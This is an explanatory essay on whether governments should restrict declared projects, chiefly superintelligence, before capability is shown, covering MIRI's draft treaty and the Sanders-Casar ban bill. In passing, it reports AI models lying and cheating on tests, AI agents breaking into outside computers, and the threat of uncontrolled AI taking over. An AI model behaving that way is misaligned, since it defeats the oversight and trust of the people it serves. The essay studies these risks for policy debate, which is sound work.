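# Should governments act on stated intentions to build dangerous technology before capability is demonstrated?

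## What stated aims, capability and low confidence mean

A company, a religious sect or a foreign state may announce that it is working on something that could do great harm before anyone knows whether it can succeed. Governments can then act on the announcement, wait for credible evidence that the project can succeed, or start with mild measures and do more as evidence accumulates. This problem is old in arms control, and it came up over human cloning in the late 1990s. The main current case is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, which several AI companies say they are trying to build.

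A stated aim is what a project says, in public or in its own documents, that it is trying to build. Capability is the demonstrated ability to build or use the dangerous technology. A project can have a stated aim, capability, both or neither.

| | Capability shown | Capability not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Aim declared | North Korea announced a nuclear test in October 2006 and carried it out six days later. | Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist, announced in 1998 that he would clone a human being, which nobody had done. |
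| Aim not declared | Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent by 2025 and denied that it wanted a bomb. | American analysts concluded in 2002 that Iraq was pursuing nuclear weapons; search teams later found no active programme. |

The lower row contains inferred aims, which outsiders attribute to a project from its conduct, regardless of what the project says. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) quotes the 2002 estimate on Iraq, in which analysts wrote that the country "probably will have a nuclear weapon during this decade" if nobody stopped it. Cases do not always fit neatly into one cell. According to Just Security's *Why War?* (2025), officials agreed that Iran could enrich uranium but disagreed about whether it could, or meant to, make the uranium into a weapon.

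The question of whether to act on stated intentions belongs in the top right cell. Seed was in that cell in 1998, and the superintelligence projects are in it now. There is far more evidence of ability for these projects than there ever was for Seed, though it is still partial.

### Intent times capability

Defence analysts have a rule of thumb for putting the two together: a threat is capability multiplied by intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced the rule to a 1958 article by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it this way:

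Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Intelligence agencies had paired capability and intent for years before Singer multiplied them. He was writing about disarmament and wanted states to hand their weapons to the United Nations. In his formula, a state with no capability poses no perceived threat, however hostile it remains. Greenhough observes that the Cold War ended because the intent disappeared instead, when the Soviet Union fell.

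Intent and capability are both estimates. Israeli and American analysts looked at much the same data on Iran in 2025 but reached different conclusions about the danger. Just Security attributes this to how they judged intent and capability.

A project that has not demonstrated an ability may still have it or develop it. If officials put its chance of success at zero, the estimated threat is also zero, even when the project has sincerely declared that it intends to kill people. Suppose officials are 90 percent sure that a project means what it says, and specialists put its chance of success anywhere from 1 to 30 percent. Multiplying the two gives a probability between 0.9 and 27 percent, which is a very wide range but does not include zero.

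In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, then in charge of the CIA's national estimates, reserved the word "possible", with no adjective attached, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and for which the analyst could give no odds. He hoped the bare word would prompt readers to make contingency plans.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of filling gaps in the evidence with the worst case. Lin (2012) quotes President Lyndon Johnson's admission that American guesses about enemy missiles "were way off" and that the country had built things it did not need. Lin adds that many analysts feel obliged to present the worst case so that policymakers know how severe the harm could be.

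Multiplying intent by capability can also mislead. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warned that a similar formula, which American officials used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists, can misdirect resources. People who are serious about a project raise money and hire staff, so intent and capability tend to rise together, and an official who averages each separately before multiplying will then underestimate the threat. Suppose a project is equally likely to be serious and rich (intent 0.8, capability 0.4) or half-hearted and poor (intent 0.2, capability 0.05). The two products are 0.32 and 0.01, which average 0.165, but multiplying the separate averages gives 0.5 × 0.225, or about 0.11, which is a third too low. Singer also had states in mind, whose factories and armies outsiders can at least try to count, whereas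 a small laboratory has much less to count.

### What officials may be doubting

"Uncertain" covers several doubts about a declared project. Officials may doubt that the people behind it intend to build the technology, since people also make announcements to raise money or frighten someone. They may doubt that this particular project can build it. Or they may doubt feasibility, meaning whether anyone can build it with foreseeable means.

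Seed's case shows why intent, feasibility and a person's own ability should be judged separately. He appeared to be serious about his plan to clone a human. The feasibility of human cloning had become much harder to dismiss a year earlier, when Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. The main reason for doubt was that Seed himself had never cloned anything.

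The probability that a project produces the danger is the product of three probabilities: that its builders intend to, that anyone could, and that this project could if anyone could. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the result is 4.5 percent. Swapping the last two gives the same result but describes quite a different situation. In the first case, the technology is feasible but the project is weak. Stopping it achieves little because somebody more competent will probably come along, and a general law may do more good than action against one builder. In the second case, the technology is doubtful but the project is strong, so the project is itself the test of whether the technology works, and what happens to it matters a great deal.

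The doubts also differ in how anyone could settle them. Kent imagined an officer briefing on an aerial photograph. The officer is almost certain that it shows a military airfield, and better evidence would settle the question. There may be no answer yet to whether the owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. A project's present competence is like the identity of the airfield, because the staff know roughly what they can do and an inspector or a spy might find out. Whether the project's leaders will still want what they now say they want is like the runway question. Feasibility differs from both because nobody yet knows whether the technology can be built, including the project's staff, so spying on them can't reveal the answer. Research can, but that research may be the very activity that worries people.

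### Probability and confidence

In March 1951 American analysts told their government that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the analysts, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind. One had been thinking of 20 percent, another of 80, and the rest were in between.

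His remedy was a short list of words tied to numbers: "almost certain" for about 93 percent, "probable" for 75, "probably not" for 30. His colleagues never adopted it as an official glossary. American intelligence agencies now have a comparable scale in *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for all of them. On that scale "unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, so an unlikely event can have nearly an even chance of happening. The lowest step, "almost no chance", covers 1 to 5 percent, and the scale has no term for anything below 1 percent.

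Confidence describes how good the evidence behind an estimate is, whatever probability the estimate gives. An insurer with forty years of claims data and a panel guessing about a machine that nobody has built may both arrive at 10 percent. A single new finding will hardly change the insurer's estimate, but it may raise the panel's to 40 percent or lower it to 1 percent.

US intelligence analysts use three labels for their confidence in a judgment. High confidence generally indicates good information or a question that allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence indicates credible information with little corroboration, and low confidence indicates fragmentary or doubtful information. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI adopted this rule to avoid confusion, but the confusion has persisted. In a paper released in 2024, researchers at the National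 Intelligence University complained that ODNI's directive had never defined the levels, that agencies applied different criteria, and that most products appeared to default to "moderate".

The most common mistake is to read "low confidence" as "low probability". In June 2025 a leaked Defense Intelligence Agency assessment concluded, with low confidence, that American bombing had delayed Iran's nuclear programme only by months. The label meant that the evidence was weak, not that a short delay was improbable.

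The two measures do constrain each other. In an invented example from the National Intelligence University researchers, an analyst can sensibly write with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but calling the invasion almost certain with low confidence is nonsense. The same reasoning applies to very low probabilities, though people seem to notice it less there. An official who gives a declared project almost no chance of success, and admits to having hardly any evidence, has claimed too much. An estimate that low needs support, such as a long record of similar projects that failed.

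Analysts judged by how often they are right have an incentive to hide their uncertainty. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of an analyst who thinks a ruler has a 60 percent chance of surviving the year. If her superiors count correct predictions, she does best by predicting flatly that he will survive, for an expected score of 0.6. If she instead divides her prediction 60–40 and earns whatever share she gave to the actual outcome, her expected score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.52. An analyst trying to maximize correct predictions would predict failure for nearly every long-shot project. She would usually be right, but she would be no help with the one that mattered.

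### Mistakes and timing

A government raises a false alarm when it acts against a project that would not have produced the danger, and misses a threat when it fails to act against one that does. Statisticians call these type I and type II errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares them to the mistakes of antivirus software, which can block a harmless program or let a malicious one through. Scientists ordinarily guard mainly against false positives, because a false belief distorts later work. Several philosophers argue that regulators should instead guard mainly against missed threats, because wrongly believing a substance is safe can be disastrous.

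Governments find out when they have missed a threat, but they usually can't confirm that an alarm was false, because once they shut a project down, nobody can observe what it would have done. Supporters and opponents of the shutdown can then both claim to have been right.

Warning time is the period between the first credible evidence of capability and the last moment when anyone can stop the harm. It may be years for a state building reactors, and far shorter for a sect with a chemistry laboratory, such as Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Waiting for evidence works only if warning time is longer than the time a government needs to act.

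Pre-emption means acting against an attack that is about to happen, and prevention means acting against a danger that may arise later. The difference matters in the law of self-defence, which requires a threatened attack to be imminent before a state may use force against it. In practice people blur the distinction. Israel's chief of staff called the 2025 strikes on Iran "preemptive", although much of Israel's fear concerned a weapon that Iran had not yet built. Action against a project that has shown no capability is nearly always prevention.

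### The parts of a precautionary rule

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) builds on an analysis by the philosopher Neil Manson, who found the same three parts in every version: a possible harm, a required state of knowledge about that harm, and a remedy. The economist Alan Randall stated this structure as a general rule: if there is evidence stronger than E of a threat more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R.

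Disputes over declared projects are mainly about E, or how much anyone must know before governments act. People on each side can often agree that the finished technology could do grave harm, and they have the same remedies to choose from.

Manson objects that if E is set at bare possibility, the rule forbids the precaution along with the activity, because the precaution might also end in catastrophe. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a fixed minimum of evidence does not fully solve this, because the harms of the precaution may meet the same minimum. If E is set very high, the rule runs into what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem, in which the more proof the rule demands, the less it applies to the uncertain cases it was meant to cover.

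Steel proposes adjusting the parts of the precautionary principle to one another. A version of the principle may justify a precaution only if that version does not also count against it, and governments should take the least costly precaution that passes this test. Steel applies the test to war as well as to chemicals, so if no version of the principle could consistently recommend invading Iraq in 2003, the principle could not justify the invasion.

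Lawyers and philosophers worked out the knowledge condition mostly for things like pesticides and greenhouse gases, which have no aims. They asked whether an activity causes a harm. A stated aim is evidence about what people will try to do, but it adds little evidence on that causal question. The environmental versions therefore don't settle whether a stated aim should count towards E, or how much. One way to make E definite is a capability threshold, a test result or other observable level of ability that officials fix in advance and that triggers a set response.

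Who has to supply the evidence matters too. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread in 1998 put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this can mean meeting a set standard before going ahead, rather than proving absolute safety, and that it gives the proponent a reason to investigate dangers it might otherwise prefer not to know about.

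### What a government can do

The mildest step is for officials to request a meeting or a voluntary promise. Next, they can require reports and make failing to report or reporting falsely an offence. After that, they can send inspectors to check the reports on site. Under licensing, the project needs permission before it proceeds, and the government can attach conditions.

Restricting inputs, such as enriched uranium, the chemicals used to make nerve agents, or advanced computer chips, affects suppliers as well as the project. Prohibition makes the activity itself a crime. Where a government's own law doesn't reach, the remaining options are sabotage, which damages a project covertly, and open force.

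The steps differ in how much evidence they produce as well as in how harsh they are. Randall wanted a remedy to protect people and also to produce evidence about the threat. Reports and inspections produce that evidence directly, and it helps show whether this project can achieve its stated aims. A ban may stop both the work and the evidence it would have produced, and an air strike can leave analysts disagreeing about what was in the building. The ranking by harshness is only rough, though. A licence that no applicant can obtain is a ban, and a company might well prefer a year of inspections to a month without chips.

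## The case for acting on stated aims

Prohibition is near the harsh end of that range. Some researchers, campaigners and legislators want governments to prohibit superintelligence now, before anyone has shown an ability to build it. Their argument has four premises:

1. AI developers say that they are trying to build superintelligence.
2. Some of the same developers say that it could be catastrophic.
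3. Nobody could undo the catastrophe.
4. Proof that somebody can build it may come too late, because the proof may be the dangerous system itself.

Advocates conclude that a stated aim of building dangerous technology is reason enough for governments to prohibit the work before they know whether it would succeed.

### The premises

In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, an essay for the campaign group ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour name OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that have publicly said they are building superintelligence. They add that Alibaba, in China, pursues it as an explicit goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic talks about "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Leahy and Alfour consider a euphemism for superintelligence. They may well be right, but that is their interpretation of the phrase,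 so Anthropic's aim is partly inferred.

Some of the people building AI have also warned of its dangers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects several of these warnings. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wrote in 2015 that superintelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent.

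Developers can have a reason to build a technology they warn against. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is also in the race to build superintelligence, has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which a company that worries about the outcome still gains nothing by stopping alone. If so, a government ban would make the companies stop together, which the worried ones can't arrange themselves. But Altman could be right to fear superintelligence even if he is wrong that OpenAI can build it, so the warnings are evidence that it would be dangerous but very weak evidence that it will arrive.

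Scher and colleagues distinguish superintelligence from other dangers of AI because they think the harm would be permanent. They think humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, large cyberattacks or even engineered diseases, but might not survive AI systems that nobody controls any longer and that are capable enough to take over. A modern AI system gets its behaviour from an automated training process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers inside it, and nobody can yet work out the system's goals from those numbers or set them by editing the numbers directly. Developers already struggle to stop their models lying and cheating on tests. They can try again when today's models fail, but they might not get a second attempt with a superintelligence.

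Advocates think an unnecessary ban is a much smaller mistake than failing to ban a dangerous technology, because a government can lift the ban later. This is mostly right, but a ban can also do lasting harm. MIRI's proposed halt might last decades, and people could die waiting for treatments that better AI would have found.

The argument about proof depends on a contrast with nuclear weapons. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, other governments learned that it could build one without having to see it used on a city. Governments may not get a similar test of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, each generation could help build a better one, and superintelligence might follow within months or a couple of years. A legislature that waited until then to act could still be holding hearings when superintelligence arrived.

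This is the easiest of the four premises to dispute. It is plausible for the finished system, but partial abilities appear earlier, and American legislators have already cited examples, including the July 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computers. The advocates need only the weaker claim that no evidence will be both strong enough to persuade sceptics and early enough to leave time to act.

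The four premises also leave out the chance of success. The advocates need it to be more than negligible, since otherwise their rule would oblige governments to prosecute people with no realistic prospect of building the technology. Scher and colleagues argue that it is, because AI went in about three years from systems that could not hold a conversation to systems that solved hard exam questions. Progress since they wrote in 2025 has made this easier to believe. So even the strongest case for acting on stated aims relies on some evidence about capability, though much less than a demonstration. How much evidence it needs depends on how likely the danger must be to justify action, and Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 percent chance of extinction as unacceptable.

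### What the advocates ask for

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. A draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the statement.

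These conditions put the burden of proof on the developers, much as the Wingspread group wanted for chemicals. Both must be met, so the ban would remain if every scientist agreed that a design was safe but most of the public still did not want it. The statement does not specify who would measure the consensus. Scientists might also struggle to agree on the safety of something that nobody may build. Work on weaker systems might get them partway to agreement, if they trusted the results to apply to stronger ones.

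Leahy and Alfour want every country to ban superintelligence, and think it good for a country to do so even if it acts alone, since a system that nobody can control first threatens the government of the country that builds it. They take a different approach to what they call precursors, the tools and resources needed to develop superintelligence, including computing power and the AI systems now in use. Precursors also help armies, biologists and programmers, so a country that gave them up alone would weaken itself. ControlAI wants international agreements to regulate and monitor precursors, with obligations that begin only once enough countries have joined. For the same reason, the group opposes a purely American ban on new data centres, which Sanders's draft bill of March 2026 would have imposed.

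The division is sensible, but a country that bans superintelligence and not its precursors bans something that does not exist while allowing all the work that leads to it. Until the agreements on precursors are in place, officials would need a way to tell when ordinary AI development had become an attempt at superintelligence. The developers' statements might be the best evidence available.

### MIRI's draft agreement

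Scher and colleagues give the most detailed answer to that difficulty. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China, partly because a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months if the United States paused alone.

The agreement would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the suggested thresholds, training with more than 10^24 operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and would be monitored for training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and they would need no permission below that. To make compliance checkable, the agreement would require any large concentration of AI chips to be in a monitored facility. The suggested cut-off is the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

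Inspectors could apply these limits without asking what a developer intends. A company that built a very large general model would break the rule whether it wanted to translate contracts or create superintelligence. The agreement would make exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars, and people could keep using existing models.

Limits on computing weaken as methods improve. Leahy and Alfour cite Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, who estimates that training GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent now costs about $73. Cheaper chips account for part of the drop. If better methods alone gave a hundredfold gain, a run of 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 10^26, and the limit would no longer be effective. MIRI's agreement therefore also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would make violations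 harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think this ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The ban would also stop some of the research that could show whether superintelligence is feasible.

The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, makes enforcement depend on stated and inferred aims. Article XII, "Protective Actions", allows a state to act when there is "credible evidence" that another state or any other actor is carrying out, or "imminently intends to conduct", activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the treaty's main prohibitions. The actor need not have signed the treaty. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, and military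 strikes on AI hardware.

The evidence has to show what the actor is doing or is about to do, and for what purpose, but not that the work would succeed. An announcement without preparations would probably not be enough. Someone in Richard Seed's position, with a plan and no laboratory, would hardly count as having an imminent intention. The case would be stronger against a company that had announced the same aim and was filling a warehouse with unregistered chips.

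The draft has several safeguards:

- **Last resort.** Sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council must come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". Any action must also be necessary and proportionate.
- **A public statement.** The acting state must explain its purpose, identify its targets, say what would end the action, and commit to stopping when that happens. It may delay the statement for security reasons.
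- **An end.** The action must stop once the treaty's agency certifies that the activity has ceased, once the chips are verifiably surrendered or destroyed, or once the acting state decides that the threat has abated. The draft forbids permanent occupation and regime change.
- **Review.** The treaty's Executive Council examines each action and reports to the members. It can refer an unjustified one for further measures.

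These constraints are real, but they are weakest where states would most need them. MIRI argues that superintelligence could follow quickly once AI automates its own research, so almost any serious case could count as time-sensitive, and the acting state could skip the milder steps. Review would come only after the strike, and in the scheme that Scher and colleagues describe, the council's first members would be the United States and China, the two states most able to carry out a strike. Members would promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind a country that never joined. Such a country would rely on the ordinary law of self-defence, where imminence refers to an attack rather than to the start of a research project.

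Article XII also has trouble passing the consistency test that the philosopher Daniel Steel applied to Iraq. A strike on data centres in a nuclear-armed country might start a nuclear war. If credible evidence of an intention is enough to justify the strike, credible evidence of escalation should count against it. The drafters acknowledge that Protective Actions are escalatory, so they want them used last. A domestic ban passes the test much more easily because it does not risk a war.

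### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced such a ban on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

Its definition of superintelligence changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the original summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. By 23 September, a system had to exceed humans "across most domains", according to the sponsors' release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also covered any system capable enough to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government.

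All of this is about what a system can do. A laboratory that promises superintelligence but delivers a mediocre chatbot has not built it, and one that never uses the word may have. This is useful because a company could otherwise escape the law by changing how it describes its systems. A ban based on the word would also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters if it followed the usage President Trump announced that same week. He told the United Nations that his government would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents, as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported.

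But officials can only measure a system that exists, and the sponsors want to stop this one from being built, so other parts of the bill apply before it exists.

| Provision | What it covers | What officials would know about the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Tests could settle it only once there is a system to test |
| Ban on precursor traits | Any system with one of six listed abilities | Tests could show the ability, but not whether it leads to superintelligence |
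| Pause | Advanced AI development, until a new federal department has set rules | Unknown when the pause begins |
| Penalties for attempts | Trying to violate or get round the bans or the pause | Perhaps never known, since the attempt may fail |

The precursor traits are characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that quotes the bill. The first of the six is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The list also includes a system's abilities to deceive humans, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the six traits. After the pause, companies would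 have to submit plans to the new department before development and get its approval before public release.

An individual who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is fair with respect to the harm they fear, but superintelligent AI has not been demonstrated, whereas nuclear weapons have been known to work since 1945.

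Criminal law ordinarily punishes attempts. American prosecutors usually have to prove that the accused meant to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it, but not that the attempt would have worked. A press release announcing a plan to build superintelligence would not be a substantial step, but if the company then began a training run, its published plan would give prosecutors much of their evidence of intent. Under the bill, a stated aim would matter most in prosecuting attempts. It would matter less for completed violations because, according to Reason, the criminal penalties also cover recklessness.

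In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders also quoted promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and described the bill as holding them to their words. But the companies promised to stop if certain dangers appeared, whereas the bill would stop them first and let them resume after the rules were in place.

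The bill had not become law by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes first, so its supporters will probably have to start again. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it from the start as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has said that he will "only encourage superintelligence". In November Casar was already talking about a "skinny bill" for the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In Britain the member of parliament Alex Sobel has proposed a similar ban with ControlAI's support, according to *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Raus, 2026), a column that opposes both bans.

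### Whether states already have a duty to act

A legal version of the argument holds that states already have a duty to one another to regulate dangerous AI. It starts from a settled rule of customary international law called due diligence. Under this rule, a state must take reasonable care that activities on its territory do not cause serious harm to other countries.

Reasonable care also includes precaution. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that due diligence requires states sponsoring deep-sea mining to act on plausible indications of risk, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. If the same standard applies to AI, the countries that host the main developers can't wait for proof of capability. The heads of those companies have themselves described the risk and put odds on it, which makes it hard to call the danger implausible.

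The argument is weakest when extended to AI. The chamber was interpreting rules about mining and the marine environment, and it saw only a trend towards making precaution part of customary law in general. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is also about the environment, and it refers to "cost-effective measures". Even if a court accepted the analogy, due diligence requires a state only to make a proper effort, by means it chooses itself. A government with a serious licensing system could say that it had complied. The argument therefore supports a duty to do something about AI before capability is certain, but a duty to prohibit would need much more support.

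### The objection that it is all marketing

Some critics don't believe the announcements. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026), a conservative column, argues that Sanders has fallen for a sales pitch. If an executive says his product might end civilisation, customers conclude that it must be powerful enough to transform their business, and investors and recruits conclude much the same.

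Advocates of a ban on superintelligence argue that governments need not work out which companies sincerely intend to build it, which is hard to check. If a company does intend to, the ban applies to a company it was meant to stop. A company that was only talking loses only a promotional claim, because the law forbids something it was never going to make.

The objection also fails to explain some of the warnings, which may be mistaken but are not obviously marketing. Altman gave his in 2015, years before OpenAI had a product to sell. Hinton and Bengio are scientists who have asked for a prohibition. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, which would stop much of what their employers do.

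However, the reply about costs is sound only for a narrow ban. Suppose a company talks about superintelligence to impress investors but earns its money from a model that writes software. A law against systems that exceed humans across most domains might cost it nothing for years, but the precursor ban could take away its product at once. As Reason points out, the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and both abilities are on the list of forbidden traits. By the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have. That complaint is strong, though Townhall's broader suggestion that the bill might cover ordinary smartphones is far-fetched.

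The pause has the same difficulty, because it stops advanced development whatever the developer's purpose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that opposes the bill, lists medical research, productivity and lower costs for families among the things at stake. ITIF (2026) doesn't put a figure on them, and Casar denies that the bill would pause all AI, but some loss of this kind is hard to avoid. A recklessness standard would add to it, since a cautious company lawyer would advise stopping well short of a line that nobody can locate exactly. Some people who take the danger seriously also have doubts about breadth. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

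Advocates' reply to the marketing objection would work if they defended only the narrow ban, but that ban would constrain companies only once someone was close to building superintelligence, which may be too late by the advocates' own fourth premise. To act earlier, they have to restrict things that are useful in themselves, which would burden a company that was only boasting nearly as much as one that meant it. Casar's skinny bill would still partly have this problem. The evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Legislators who wanted to ban AI that builds better AI would have to decide how much of that ordinary work to allow.

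## The case for waiting for evidence of capability

People who want to wait think a government should see some evidence that somebody can build superintelligence before restricting the work. They do not usually deny that it could be dangerous. Basing policy on evidence is hardly controversial in principle. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how two American administrations with sharply different views of regulation both directed federal agencies to do so. That agreement does not settle how much evidence a government needs about a machine that does not exist yet.

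There are four main arguments for waiting, and each could be right even if the others are wrong.

### Announcements are cheap

An announcement costs almost nothing, and developers who want investors have a reason to make one whether or not they can deliver. Suppose officials think one developer in ten is serious. If 90 percent of serious developers announce a grand aim and 80 percent of the rest do too, an announcement should raise the officials' estimate only from 10 percent to about 11 percent. Purchases and test results are better evidence because they are expensive or impossible to fake.

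AI has been connected with fundraising since it got its name. The linguist Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth. Talk about future systems can also distract legislators from the products a company is already selling, a motive O'Shaughnessy (2023) described in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. When Sam Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences that were "not for what these models are capable of today" and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

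This is a good reason not to treat an announcement as proof. It is less persuasive about the leading AI companies, which also have working systems and spend enormous sums, although they would buy many of the same chips just to sell chatbots. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have also wanted more government oversight than President Trump does, according to the Los Angeles Times. That would be odd if their warnings were only a sales pitch, but a company may willingly accept strict rules for systems it has not built.

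### Early rules may aim at the wrong thing

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should keep to existing law until they understand AI's marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds beyond that of existing computer systems. For example, a chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk if a search engine finds the same instructions.

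Casado's evidence is past fears that did not come true. Many people thought GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years, and he says the effect on security has been minimal. People also expected deepfakes to distort the 2024 presidential election, but he knows of no meaningful example. Rules written in response to either fear would have restricted the wrong thing.

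Raus objects that superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. Legislators can write a legal definition, but the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed theirs within three weeks. Even a rule that looks exact can be arbitrary. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) found "no solid evidence" for the training computation thresholds that triggered European and American rules at the time.

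In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare the problem to the start of the Industrial Revolution. They argue that people at the time could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. This is a stronger argument against banning specific technical traits than against requiring developers to report what they are building, because a list of banned traits may soon be outdated, while a reporting rule can still work after many unexpected changes in the technology.

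### The costs come first

Daniel Castro, the president of ITIF, says in his statement on the Sanders and Casar bill that AI's benefits are "already tangible", while the dire risks mostly "remain speculative". A ban that blocks a useful product causes a certain loss, but it prevents a catastrophe only if one would otherwise have happened.

O'Shaughnessy makes a more precise version of the argument. Requiring a licence before training would make it harder for small companies and open-source developers to compete. Governments often accept such drawbacks under uncertainty, but he thinks the trade-off is especially poor when a measure addresses only superintelligence. A measure that also reduces fraud or discrimination has some value even if superintelligence never arrives.

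The benefit shrinks further if other countries carry on. Castro expects China to continue whatever the United States does. In *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the Democratic congressman Sam Liccardo argues that no amount of regulation will stop AI development and that slowing it would let China write the rules. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe from superintelligence and an American ban would prevent one in five such catastrophes. The ban would then lower the chance by 2 percentage points, and Americans would bear its full burden whether or not it prevented a catastrophe.

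Castro's contrast only partly holds. The tangible benefits come from existing systems, whereas a ban on future advances would mostly give up future benefits, which are also predictions. Castro himself says that more capable systems "could" accelerate medical breakthroughs. His argument is stronger against the bill's ban on precursor traits, which would affect products people use now.

### A power to punish aims invites abuse

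A court can have an expert test what a machine does, but its maker's aims are harder to check. Officials have to piece them together from speeches, memos and purchases, and they choose which ones to stress. A government that disliked a company could probably find one grandiose sentence in its publicity to use against it. Acting on aims that were only inferred is more dangerous still, as the invasion of Iraq in 2003 showed.

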